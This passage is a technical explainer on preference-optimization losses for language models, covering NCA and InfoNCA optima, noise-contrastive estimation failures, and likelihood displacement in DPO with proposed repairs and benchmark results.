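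$$u(x,y) = \frac{r(x,y)}{\alpha} - \log Z(x), \qquad Z(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}\big].$$

With two responses, InfoNCA becomes DPO as α → 0, because the weight of the better response goes to 1 and that of the other to 0, which leaves $-\log\sigma(u_w-u_l)$. This limit corresponds to a dataset with a single label for each pair. At α = 1, the weights are the two responses' Bradley–Terry preference probabilities, so InfoNCA equals the DPO loss averaged over the labels of many judges.

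### What β does to the optimum

Ma and Collins's objection to the binary loss seems not to apply to NCA when β = 1. A language model's probabilities sum to one for every prompt, so the average of $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over responses from the reference policy is always 1. With β = 1, that ratio is $e^{u}$, so the score is automatically self-normalized.

But Chen and colleagues set β to 0.01 in one set of experiments and 0.1 in another. The stated optimum still requires $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{u}] = 1$, where $e^u$ is now the ratio raised to the power β. For β between 0 and 1 this power is a concave function, so Jensen's inequality gives

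$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\!\beta}\right] \;\le\; \left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right]\right)^{\!\beta} = 1,$$

with equality only if the policy hasn't moved from the reference at all. For β above 1 the inequality reverses, again with equality only at the reference. Unless β = 1 or all responses have the same reward, no normalized policy can reach NCA's stated optimum.

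The gap can be large. In the first example, the reference probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the rewards are 0, log 2 and log 4, and α = 1. The target is (0.375, 0.375, 0.25), and the stated optimum has $e^u$ equal to 0.625, 1.25 and 2.5. At β = 0.1, reaching that optimum would require the policy to multiply the reference probabilities by the tenth powers of these numbers, and the results sum to about 956. A language model's probabilities must sum to 1, so training finds a compromise. Minimizing the NCA loss with the exact Z over normalized policies gives about (0.005, 0.365, 0.630), which makes C the most probable response even though it is the least probable under the target.

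InfoNCA avoids this obstacle because C(x) can take whatever value makes the policy sum to one. Its optimum still differs from the target that Chen and colleagues state. Dividing $u = r/\alpha + C(x)$ by β gives a log-ratio of r/(αβ) plus an offset, so the effective temperature is αβ. In the example with β = 0.1, response C gets 99.7% of the probability. For DPO with averaged labels, α = 1 and the effective temperature is β, as it should be. Chen and colleagues' main experiments use α = β = 0.01 by default, which makes the effective temperature 0.0001.

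### Estimating Z from K responses

The theorem behind each loss includes the true Z(x). In practice, the losses replace Z(x) with an estimate from the K responses in the dataset, and this estimate produces the softmax weights.

InfoNCA loses nothing by this. Its weights sum to one within each list, so each list gives a proper cross-entropy, and the same u = r/α + C(x) minimizes all of them. This minimizer also doesn't depend on which model wrote the responses, provided that every response can occur.

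For NCA the estimate changes the optimum. Suppose β = 1 and the K responses are independent samples from the reference policy. The same response y then appears in many lists, with different competitors. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to u(x,y) to zero gives

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = K\cdot\mathbb{E}\big[\,w(y)\;\big|\;y\text{ is in the list}\,\big].$$

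A weight can't exceed 1, so no response can become more than K times as probable as it was under the reference policy, however high its reward. The equation also means that NCA's optimum is the distribution we get by drawing K responses from the reference policy and selecting one of them, each with probability equal to its weight.

| NCA with β = 1 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
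| Z estimated from 2 responses | 0.504 | 0.350 | 0.146 |
| Z estimated from 4 responses | 0.442 | 0.371 | 0.187 |
| Exact Z (the target) | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.250 |

As α → 0, the winner is the best of the K responses. With two responses and α = 1, the winner is the response a Bradley–Terry judge would prefer, so NCA has the same optimum as ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses. The policies' probabilities sum to one, and the policies approach the target as K grows, but impractically slowly at low temperatures. Matrenok and colleagues calculated their figure of 10⁴⁰ samples for a temperature of 0.1.

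If another model wrote the responses, the estimate approaches the average of $e^{r/\alpha}$ under that model instead of under the reference policy. This adds another error to the level, and the resulting u is generally not self-normalized even at β = 1.

NCA selects a single policy, whereas DPO leaves a whole family of them. In the example from the DPO section, the reference probabilities of A, B and C are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and people compare only A and B, choosing B 80% of the time. Pairwise NCA with β = 1 gives $e^u$ the values 0.4 for A and 1.6 for B, and hence the policy (0.16, 0.48, 0.36). The ratio of B to A is right, but the share of C should be 0.158. NCA sets the absolute values of $e^u$ by treating the two compared responses as a fair sample of all responses, and a loss on A and B alone has no information with which to correct that assumption. *Normalized Rewards for Preference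 Optimization* (2026) makes a different assumption and proposes keeping the total probability of A and B at its reference value, which would leave C at 0.30 in this example.

With one label per pair, the NCA loss becomes

$$-\log\sigma(u_w) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-u_w) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-u_l).$$

*Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) notes that if we treat the two scores as independent, the preferred response's score has a finite optimum at $u_w$ = log 2, while the rejected response's score keeps falling. At β = 0.1, a score of log 2 means the response is 1,024 times as probable as under the reference policy. At β = 0.01 the factor is 2¹⁰⁰, so a response of 100 tokens, each with probability one half under the reference, would have to become certain.

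### What the experiments found

Chen and colleagues first trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, which has about 64,000 prompts, each with four responses that GPT-4 rated from 0 to 10. For the DPO baseline they kept only the best response and one other. On MT-bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of 10, the starting model scored 6.45, DPO 7.34, NCA 7.52 and InfoNCA 7.63. In a human comparison against the DPO baseline, NCA won 59.4% and InfoNCA won 56.9%. A version of DPO that paired the best response with each of the other three won 58.1%, so the extra responses may have mattered more than the loss in that comparison.

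Both new losses generally improved as K went from 2 to 4. Chen and colleagues say that K affects how accurately the loss can estimate Z(x). A better estimate can't be the main reason InfoNCA improved, because its optimum doesn't depend on the estimate, yet its MT-bench score rose slightly more than NCA's. Extra responses also supply more training signal. The experiments didn't test the soft reward weights much either. If the ratings enter the weights on their original scale, as in the published pseudocode, a lead of half a point at α = 0.01 makes one weight e⁵⁰ times another, so the training in effect chose the single best response.

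The second experiment used pairs of correct and incorrect solutions from UltraInteract, a reasoning dataset, with β = 0.1. The numbers below are averages over eight reasoning, coding and mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before alignment | DPO | NCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 24.5 | 25.5 | 35.7 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 56.3 | 50.1 | 57.9 |

For the smaller model, nearly all of NCA's lead over DPO comes from three sets of school-level word problems (GSM-Plus, SVAMP and ASDiv), and NCA did worse than DPO on the coding test HumanEval. For the larger model, NCA's lead is spread more widely across the tests. The probability of the preferred responses fell during DPO training and rose during NCA training. Chen and colleagues suggest that this explains the difference on reasoning tasks, where the preferred response is often the correct answer.

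The gradients show how NCA produces this rise without reaching its stated optimum. At the start, when every $u$ is zero, pairwise NCA raises $u_w$ and lowers $u_l$ with equal weight, 1/4 each. DPO does the same with weight 1/2 each, so both methods start in the same direction. If both log-probabilities then fall 20 nats below the reference, DPO still weights the two responses equally, because the difference between them is zero. At β = 0.1, NCA raises the preferred response with about 14 times the weight it uses to lower the rejected one. At β = 0.01 the factor is only 1.4, because $u$ has barely moved from zero.

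*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) shows NCA with β = 0.01 in TRL, a widely used training library, and comments that a small β makes the absolute-likelihood term dominate. The calculation indicates the opposite, since a smaller β lets the log-probabilities fall further before NCA behaves differently from DPO. *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026) uses NCA for mathematical reasoning and values it partly because the loss splits into separate terms for each response, so one can study the gradient on a correct solution without reference to the incorrect one.

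### When the negatives are too easy

NCE's guarantees assume unlimited data and a perfect optimizer. If the noise is very different from the data, a classifier can separate the two almost perfectly and still estimate their density ratio poorly, a problem researchers call the density chasm.

*Analyzing and Improving the Optimization Landscape of Noise-Contrastive Estimation* (Liu, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) analyses a very simple case, in which data and noise are one-dimensional Gaussians with variance 1 and means a distance R apart. The parameters to estimate are the mean of the data and the log of the normalizing constant. If the model starts at the noise distribution, the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The minimum loss is between 0.5 and 2 times exp(−R²/8), which is a few millionths for R = 10. Near the minimum, an error of size δ in the parameters adds only about $R\,e^{-R^2/8}\,\delta^2$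 to the loss, so an error of 0.1 at R = 10 changes it by less than one millionth.

Liu and colleagues prove that gradient descent with standard step sizes needs a number of steps exponential in R² to get close to the correct parameters, and that Newton's method with standard step sizes also needs exponentially many. They assume exact gradients, as if from infinite data, so more data would not fix this. The loss would fall from 0.69 to almost zero while the mean was still wrong, so a developer watching it might reasonably stop too early.

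Gutmann and Hyvärinen suggest choosing noise that resembles the data, for example in its covariance. *Pitfalls of Gaussians as a noise distribution in NCE* (Lee, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2023) shows that this can fail badly in high dimensions. In its example, the data have independent coordinates with density proportional to exp(−x⁴/σ⁴), a single smooth hump only slightly different in shape from a Gaussian. The noise is a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance. In one dimension, a standard measure of overlap between the two is 0.9905, where 1 means identical. Overlaps of independent coordinates multiply, so the overlap is about 0.00007 in 1,000 dimensions and around 10⁻⁵¹ in the 12,288 dimensions of a small colour image.

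The curvature of the loss at the optimum shrinks exponentially with the dimension d. Lee and colleagues also prove that, with n samples, the mean squared error of the exact minimizer is exp(Ω(d))/n, which grows at least exponentially in d for fixed n. This is worse than slow training, because even an optimizer that found the minimum immediately would return a poor estimate.

One remedy, from Liu and colleagues, keeps the noise and changes the training. Rescaling every gradient to the same length solves the two-Gaussian problem in a polynomial number of steps, because the gradient and the curvature shrink by the same exponential factor. For the wider class of exponential families that meet some smoothness conditions, they also replace the logistic loss with an exponential one, which guarantees a polynomial number of steps. They warn that the exponential loss can be numerically unstable when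 data and noise are far apart, which is when it is most needed.

Another approach, as Gutmann and colleagues describe, is to divide the gap between the data and the noise into smaller ones. Rhodes and others place intermediate distributions between the two, train a classifier for each neighbouring pair, and add up the estimated log-ratios. Each classification is then hard enough to be informative. This requires more training, since a high-dimensional problem may need many intermediate distributions. Diffusion models also divide the path between data and noise into levels, and classification across those levels comes up again with score matching.

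Yu, Zhang and colleagues, in *"Noisier" Noise Contrastive Estimation is (Almost) Maximum Likelihood*, change only the weight of the noise term, multiplying it by a number M. If ρ is the model's ratio of data density to noise density, each point then contributes to the gradient with weight M/(M + ρ). With M = 1, this weight almost vanishes wherever the data are much denser than the noise, the region most important to learn. As M grows, all the weights approach 1 and the gradient approaches that of maximum likelihood. With n samples, though, a large M also makes the gradient noisier, and Yu and colleagues predict that the best M grows no faster than √n. A million samples would allow an M of perhaps a thousand to ten thousand, while a gap of 30 nats means ratios around 10¹³, so weighting alone can't close a gap that wide. Yu and colleagues combine it with intermediate distributions or a penalty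 on the ratio. On two standard image datasets, the resulting models generated images in one or ten steps, matching or surpassing the best existing methods with up to half the training iterations.

### Preference pairs as noise

In preference data, the negatives are responses from language models, which resemble the positives far more than Gaussian noise resembles a photograph. *Sequence-level Large Language Model Training with Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that any reasonable language model can already tell real text from noise, so its method trains the model to discriminate better than a reference model does.

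The size of the gap depends on where the two responses come from. If both are sampled from the reference policy, any response is at most twice as probable among winners as under the reference policy, so the KL divergence between the two distributions is at most log 2, or 0.69 nats. If the winner is the best of K responses, the divergence is at most log K. A chasm usually means tens of nats, so the exponential results of Liu, Lee and their colleagues have little bearing on this kind of data.

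They matter more when the preferred response comes from a person or a stronger model and the rejected one from a weaker model. Small differences accumulate over a long text, so two models that differ by 0.1 nats per token differ by 30 nats over 300 tokens. A classifier could then separate their responses by length or phrasing, and its preference accuracy would be close to 100% even if it had learned nothing about quality. Neither theorem covers this case directly, since both concern simple parametric families and fixed noise, but the cause is the same. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) reports that an earlier alignment method based on estimating a density ratio is unstable, partly because the ratio diverges when one distribution produces responses that the other never does. It instead compares one distribution with a mixture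 of both, which keeps the ratio bounded.

Fresh negatives from the current policy would also keep the classification hard. Gutmann and colleagues show that if the negatives come from the current model at every step, and the model is normalized, the NCE gradient is a noisy version of the maximum-likelihood gradient. Raising or lowering the log-probability of a language model's own random samples has zero expected gradient, because the probabilities must sum to one. The negatives therefore contribute nothing on average, and the expected update is the same as fine-tuning on the positives. *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (2025) starts from this connection with maximum likelihood and treats the choice of rejected responses as a sampling problem.

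Rejected responses in a preference dataset differ from such samples in two ways. Judges rated them worse, so lowering their probability does change the policy on average. They are also usually fixed before training begins. As the policy moves away from the reference, it becomes less likely to produce them, yet ordinary DPO keeps lowering their probability.

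## Where the probability goes when both responses become less likely

DPO training often lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected response, and the lost probability goes to other responses. Razin, Malladi and colleagues named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). They define it as occurring when training reduces the preference loss but leaves the average log-probability of the preferred responses lower than at the start. They call it benign when the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic when those responses are much worse.

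### Training on one token, and training on refusals

In Razin and colleagues' simplest experiment, each prompt presents a statement, and the model says whether it agrees using a single token. They chose a preferred token, such as "No", and a rejected token, such as "Never". They fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens and then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

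| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Some of the tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes, and "Yes" with a leading space |

The largest fall in the table is harmless, because Llama's "Yes" lost probability to other spellings of the same answer. Gemma's "No" fell much less, but the tokens that gained probability included "yes" and "Yeah". The size of a fall is therefore a poor guide to how harmful it is. Razin and colleagues found similar results with IPO instead of DPO, and with models that had not gone through the fine-tuning step.

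They then tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. For each request in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe prompts, the model wrote two responses, and a judge model labelled each as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred over non-refusals, and a reward model chose between responses with the same label. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. The training aimed only to increase refusals, so the drop was not a side effect of teaching the models to be helpful.

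For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. These pairs resemble "No" and "Never" because DPO widened the gap between the two refusals while both lost probability to compliant answers. Refusal rates fell when Razin and colleagues trained only on these pairs. They also fell after training only on pairs of compliant answers, which is harder to explain, since one might expect refusals to gain probability when compliant answers lose it. Pairs of one refusal and one compliant answer caused less displacement.

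### What the loss allows and what a gradient step does

Because the DPO loss ignores any factor common to both probabilities, it allows them to fall together or to rise together. To see which happens, let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses with respect to the model's parameters. A small DPO step on one pair moves the parameters in the direction $g_w - g_l$, so to first order

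$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w) \propto \|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle, \qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_l) \propto \langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2 .$$

The difference between the two changes is proportional to $\|g_w-g_l\|^2$, which is never negative, so the gap between the log-probabilities grows as intended. But both log-probabilities fall if $\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$ lies between $\|g_w\|^2$ and $\|g_l\|^2$. This requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient to be longer.

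Training on a single pair cannot make both responses less likely if every response has its own adjustable score. The change in $\log\pi(y_w)$ is then proportional to $1-\pi(y_w)+\pi(y_l)$, which is always positive. Displacement on a single pair therefore requires responses to share parameters.

A model with one shared number can reproduce the result for "No" and "Never". A language model turns the text so far into a vector, called the hidden embedding, and scores each possible next token by the inner product of that embedding and the token's vector. Suppose the embedding is a single number z, and the token vectors are 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". Fixed offsets make the starting probabilities 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10. The score of "No" minus that of "Never" equals z plus a constant, so DPO raises z. Raising z by 2 adds 2 to the score of "Yes" and subtracts 2 from that of "No" and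 4 from that of "Never".

| | Yes | No | Never | DPO loss (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.693 |
| After training z | 0.870 | 0.128 | 0.002 | 0.127 |
| After training separate scores | 0.043 | 0.941 | 0.016 | 0.127 |

The last two rows have the same loss and the same ratio of "No" to "Never". The loss allows both outcomes, and how the model represents the tokens determines which one training reaches. With the shared number, the easiest way to favour "No" over "Never" is to make the answer more positive, which favours "Yes" most.

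### Three explanations

Razin and colleagues develop this idea into a theory of similar representations. They treat the hidden embeddings and the token vectors as the trainable parameters. For one-token responses, they show that the preferred token loses more probability the better its vector aligns with that of the rejected token. The tokens that gain most are those whose vectors align with the difference between the two. For longer responses, the hidden embeddings matter as well. Let $E_w$ and $E_l$ be the sums of the hidden embeddings over the positions of the preferred and rejected responses. Their measure of similarity, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score, is

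$$\text{CHES} = \langle E_w, E_l\rangle - \|E_w\|^2 .$$

This has the same form as the condition for the preferred response to fall, with embeddings in place of gradients. To test it, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by their score, took groups of 512 from different parts of the ranking, and trained on each group separately. The log-probability of the preferred responses fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the low-scoring groups. Edit distance, the cause proposed in an earlier explanation, did not predict the falls. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often the longer one, which fits the requirement that it have the longer gradient.

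Another explanation is the "squeezing effect", which Guo and colleagues attribute to a 2025 paper by Ren and Sutherland. When a gradient step lowers the probability of one token in a softmax, it raises the scores of the others in proportion to their current probabilities. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and a gradient step of size 1 lowers the log-probability of the third. The new probabilities are about 0.956, 0.043 and 0.002. The middle token loses more than half its probability even though it wasn't the rejected token, and the most likely token gains. A preferred response that contains tokens like the middle one can lose probability in the same way.

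Squeezing cannot explain the single-token runs. Where the preferred and rejected responses follow the same text, raising the preferred token subtracts from each token's score an amount proportional to that token's probability, but lowering the rejected token adds the same amount back. This cancellation stops once the responses diverge, because their tokens then follow different texts. Squeezing could then affect the rejected response's later tokens and spread through shared parameters to the preferred response. For long responses, the experiments of Razin and colleagues do not separate this effect from that of similarity.

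The remaining explanation is the loss itself. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, show that DPO's loss also follows from a much weaker objective than the usual one. In this objective, the penalty for leaving the reference policy applies only to responses in the dataset. Unseen responses carry no penalty, so any leftover probability goes to the best of them, whose reward we can call $r_{\max}$. A response in the dataset keeps probability only up to the point where its reward minus its marginal penalty equals $r_{\max}$:

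$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) = r_{\max}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)-r_{\max}}{\beta} - 1\right).$$

For two responses in the dataset, $r_{\max}$ cancels from the difference of the log-ratios, just as Z(x) does, leaving the same DPO loss. But if some unseen response is at least as good as the preferred one, the optimal probability of the preferred response is at most 1/e, or 37%, of its reference value. Most datasets have only two responses per prompt, so a response better than the preferred one almost certainly exists.

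But training will not necessarily find a given policy that fits the loss. The clearest evidence comes from the low-scoring groups in UltraFeedback, where the same loss made the preferred responses more likely. The loss allows their probability to move in either direction, and the model's representations determine which way it moves. The single-token runs show that several older explanations, including long responses and conflicts among many training examples, are not necessary for preferred responses to become less likely.

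### Repairs that change the data or fix the pair's level

If similar pairs cause the push, removing them should help. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores, DPO raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but when they kept more, refusal rates fell again. Adding an ordinary fine-tuning term for the preferred responses to the loss also prevented the fall, but increased refusals less than filtering did.

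Other repairs keep the data and make the loss depend on the level of the pair's probabilities. Let $h_w$ and $h_l$ be the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses to the reference policy. Asadi and colleagues, whose method C-3DPO later became C2-DPO, turn their constraint on the sum of the pair's log-probabilities into a penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta h_w-\beta h_l\big) + \lambda\,(h_w+h_l)^2 .$$

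If the penalty holds the sum of the log-probabilities constant, the preferred response must become more likely whenever the rejected one becomes less likely. In practice λ was 0.0002, so the penalty only discouraged displacement. An alternative constraint applies to the sum of the probabilities, so the preferred response can gain at most the probability the rejected one started with. If the two start equally likely, the preferred response can at most double in probability, a gain of 0.69 nats, which is very little for a long text. The logarithmic version did better than this alternative in comparisons against DPO.

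*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* also preserves the pair's total, but computes it from length-normalized probabilities $\bar\pi(y)=\pi(y)^{1/|y|}$, where |y| is the number of tokens. Its method, N-DPO, length-normalizes the DPO loss and adds the penalty

$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w)+\bar\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)+\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)^{2}.$$

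Length normalization makes the penalty much smaller. If two 100-token responses each lose 10 nats of log-probability, the penalty is 0.01λ with normalization and 100λ without it.

The paper also traces displacement to individual tokens. After DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the log-probabilities of most tokens had changed by less than 2.5 nats, but the most affected token in each response had typically lost about 10. A few outlier tokens therefore account for much of the fall in a response's probability, which may be why a model can still write well even though its preferred responses have become far less likely. The penalty's gradient is largest for tokens with very low probability, so N-DPO acts mainly on these outliers and hardly changes the rest.

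The following results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on UltraFeedback. AlpacaEval 2 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 and corrects for length. The benchmark average covers seven tests of knowledge and common sense. "DPO + fine-tuning" adds a term that raises the preferred response's probability at every step, and DPOP adds a penalty when that probability falls below its value under the reference model.

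| Method | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Change in benchmark average |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 18.84% | – |
| DPO | 21.72% | −3.25 |
| N-DPO | 24.97% | +3.04 |
| DPO + fine-tuning | 4.12% | +0.53 |
| DPOP | 15.92% | +1.38 |

N-DPO's win rate is about 15% higher than DPO's in relative terms (the paper's text reports a gain of over 20%). Its win rates were also higher than DPO's on Mistral-7B-Instruct, by 1.8 percentage points, and on OLMo-7B-SFT, by 0.9. On AlpacaEval 2, the two methods designed to keep up the preferred response's probability did worse than no preference training. *Rethinking DPO* offers a possible reason for the poor result with fine-tuning. With the common settings β = 0.1 and a fine-tuning weight of 1, the fine-tuning term pushes the preferred response at least ten times as hard as DPO does, so the remaining preference signal may be too weak to have much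 effect.

*Rethinking DPO* instead replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with the mixture $\lambda\pi_\theta(y_l)+(1-\lambda)\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)$. The mixture can't fall below $(1-\lambda)\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)$, so pushing the rejected response's probability toward zero soon stops reducing the loss. For a single pair, if the loss never rises during training, the preferred response keeps at least $1-\lambda$ of its reference probability, which is half when $\lambda = 0.5$.

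### PRO and the responses no one has labelled

Guo and colleagues' method, PRO, relies on their split of the DPO loss into two terms. Let p be the rate at which people prefer one response to another, and let d be the difference between their implicit rewards. Since $\log\sigma(d)-\log\sigma(-d)=d$, the DPO loss for the pair equals

$$-\big(p-\tfrac12\big)\,d \;-\; \tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(d)+\log\sigma(-d)\big].$$

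Guo and colleagues call the first term the optimizer and the second the regularizer. Averaged over pairs, the optimizer weights log π(y) by a score s(y), the response's average win rate minus one half. The PRO loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PRO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{labelled}}\big[s(y)\log\pi_\theta(y)\big] - \frac{\alpha}{4}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2}\big[\log\sigma(d)+\log\sigma(-d)\big].$$

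The second average runs over the labelled responses and the hyper response, which merges all the others. A large enough α guarantees that an optimum exists. For pairwise data, α = 1/η² is sufficient, where η is the labelled responses' share of the regularizer's weight. At that value, PRO is equivalent to DPO with invented data in which every comparison with the hyper response is a tie. The ties determine the level of the probabilities, but they also weaken the learned preference. If people prefer B to A 80% of the time in the earlier three-response example, PRO with η = 1/2 predicts only 65%.

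For long texts, the hyper response has almost all the probability under both the trained and the reference policy, so its log-ratio is close to zero. The ties then pull each labelled response toward its own reference probability, which keeps the pair from collapsing. Guo and colleagues argue that fixing the hyper response's total also stops any single unseen response from growing indefinitely. But when that total is nearly 1, a single bad response could still take almost all the probability without changing the loss. The same is true under C2-DPO's penalties, because any two particular long texts start with a negligible share of the probability. These repairs can affect unseen responses only indirectly, by changing the direction in which the shared parameters move.

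The indirect effect can still be useful. Guo and colleagues trained a Mistral 7B model on UltraFeedback and reported each method's best result over a range of β. PRO scored 6.06 on MT-Bench against DPO's 5.52, and 29.0 against 19.2 on IFEval, which tests following precise instructions. On AlpacaEval 2, PRO's length-corrected win rate was higher (20.2% against 18.4%), but its uncorrected rate was slightly lower. When they trained a Pythia model on a different dataset, DPO's responses grew much longer as their win rate fell, while PRO's length and win rate stayed stable.

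### Weakening the rejected term, and changing the divergence

DPO-Shift, from Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a number f between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta h_w - f\,\beta h_l\big).$$

A small gradient step now raises the preferred response's probability whenever $\|g_w\|^2$ exceeds $f\langle g_w,g_l\rangle$, which is an easier condition to meet than DPO's. However, the normalizing constant no longer cancels. If we start from rewards instead of log-ratios, a term (1 − f)β log Z(x) remains, and the loss omits it. Multiplying both probabilities by M adds (1 − f)β log M to the margin, so raising both together lowers the loss.

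Yang and colleagues calculated that, compared with DPO, weakening the rejected term would make the preferred response more likely in 71.4% of UltraFeedback's test pairs but shrink its margin over the rejected response in 81.7%. MT-Bench scores reflect this trade-off. Llama 3 8B scored 6.51 with DPO, 6.74 with f = 0.9 and 6.12 with f = 0.5. For Qwen 2 7B, no fixed f beat DPO's 6.88, but raising f gradually from 0.95 to 1 gave 7.04. Setting f above 1 is risky, since Llama produced unreadable text at f = 1.05.

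Pipano and colleagues change the penalty in the original objective. An f-divergence measures the distance between two policies as the average, over responses from the reference policy, of a function f of the ratio $t=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. (This f is unrelated to the number in DPO-Shift.) The KL divergence uses $t\log t$. The normalizing constant no longer appears as a simple factor, but a multiplier that is the same for every response to a prompt still cancels between two of them, which leaves

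$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta f'(t_w)-\beta f'(t_l)\big).$$

Earlier work required f to be convex, but Pipano and colleagues show that, for smooth functions whose slope has a limit at zero, the derivation works exactly when that limit is minus infinity. They also show that unless f has its minimum at t = 1 or above, the preferred response is guaranteed to become less likely under the weaker objective. The minimum of $t\log t$ is at 1/e, which gives the factor of 37%. Their proposal, SquaredPO, uses $f(t)=\tfrac12(\log t)^2$, which has its minimum at 1 and isn't convex. Its slope is $(\log t)/t$, so the loss resembles DPO with β divided by t.

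They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarize Reddit posts with DPO and SquaredPO, both at β = 0.01. Of the preferred responses that became less likely in DPO's first epoch, 99.63% continued to fall in each of the next three. With SquaredPO, the share was 4.21%. DPO's summaries beat the original model's 51.8% of the time after one epoch but 34.7% after four. SquaredPO's win rates were 50.8% and 51.0%, so it avoided DPO's decline without clearly improving on the original model.

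Pipano and colleagues suggest that SquaredPO works because its effective β rises when the preferred response becomes less likely. The formula doesn't fully support this, because the effective β of the rejected response rises too when that response becomes less likely. Suppose the preferred response is at its reference probability and the rejected one is at half of its own. Halving both probabilities triples the margin in the loss, so the SquaredPO loss decreases even though both responses have become less likely. Early saturation of the loss may explain more. At β = 0.01, the DPO loss reaches 0.05 only when the log-ratios are about 300 nats apart. The SquaredPO loss reaches 0.05 when the log-probability of the rejected response has fallen by about 4.3 nats and that of the preferred one hasn't changed, which leaves little loss to reduce. Pipano and colleagues prove only that their condition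 on the minimum is necessary, and preferred responses still became less likely under SquaredPO, though by less.

### When a fall accompanies better answers

Razin and colleagues acknowledge that displacement may often be benign in general instruction tuning. DPO caused displacement in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but still improved its win rate on AlpacaEval 2. The preferred response in a dataset is only the better of two samples, so if the model can write something better still, that answer should gain probability at the expense of both. Asadi and colleagues observed that raising the probability of the preferred response doesn't always give the best model, and that the best performance usually came with higher probabilities for some unseen answers. DPO-Shift with f = 0.95 predicted the preferred responses far better than DPO did, with a perplexity of 4.5 against 19.0, but neither model trained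 at that setting beat DPO on MT-Bench.

Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, argue that the fall in likelihood can be part of reaching the target. Suppose the reference policy gives three responses probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the ideal policy is flatter, at 0.59, 0.21 and 0.21. The most common response has to lose probability, and if the preferred responses come from the reference policy, many of them will be common ones like this. Won and colleagues measure the effect with the distribution proportional to $\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, which shows where the target adds probability. When this distribution has high entropy, learning it spreads probability out and the log-likelihoods of typical responses fall. They report that this entropy is usually high for instruction-following datasets, and that learning high-entropy data is associated with better general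 instruction following, and low-entropy data with better results on knowledge questions.

This is an argument against treating every fall in probability as a fault, and it fits the poor results of methods that raise the preferred response's probability unconditionally. The argument is less reassuring for safety training. Refusals are a small and well-defined part of all possible responses, so when a refusal loses probability, many of the responses that could replace it are harmful. Razin and colleagues found that this happens in practice.

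### A check on samples from the reference policy

One check that takes little compute is to sample responses from the reference policy and average the ratio of their new probability to their old one. The expected value is always 1 because the trained policy's probabilities sum to 1, a constraint that the loss ignores. If the sample average is far below 1, the sample has missed responses that now hold much of the trained policy's probability. For example, if certain responses make up 99.9% of the reference policy's output but only 30% of the trained policy's, a hundred samples will all come from this group about nine times in ten, and their average ratio will then be around 0.3. The expectation is still 1 because the other responses, which the reference policy produces once in a thousand times, have an average ratio of 700.

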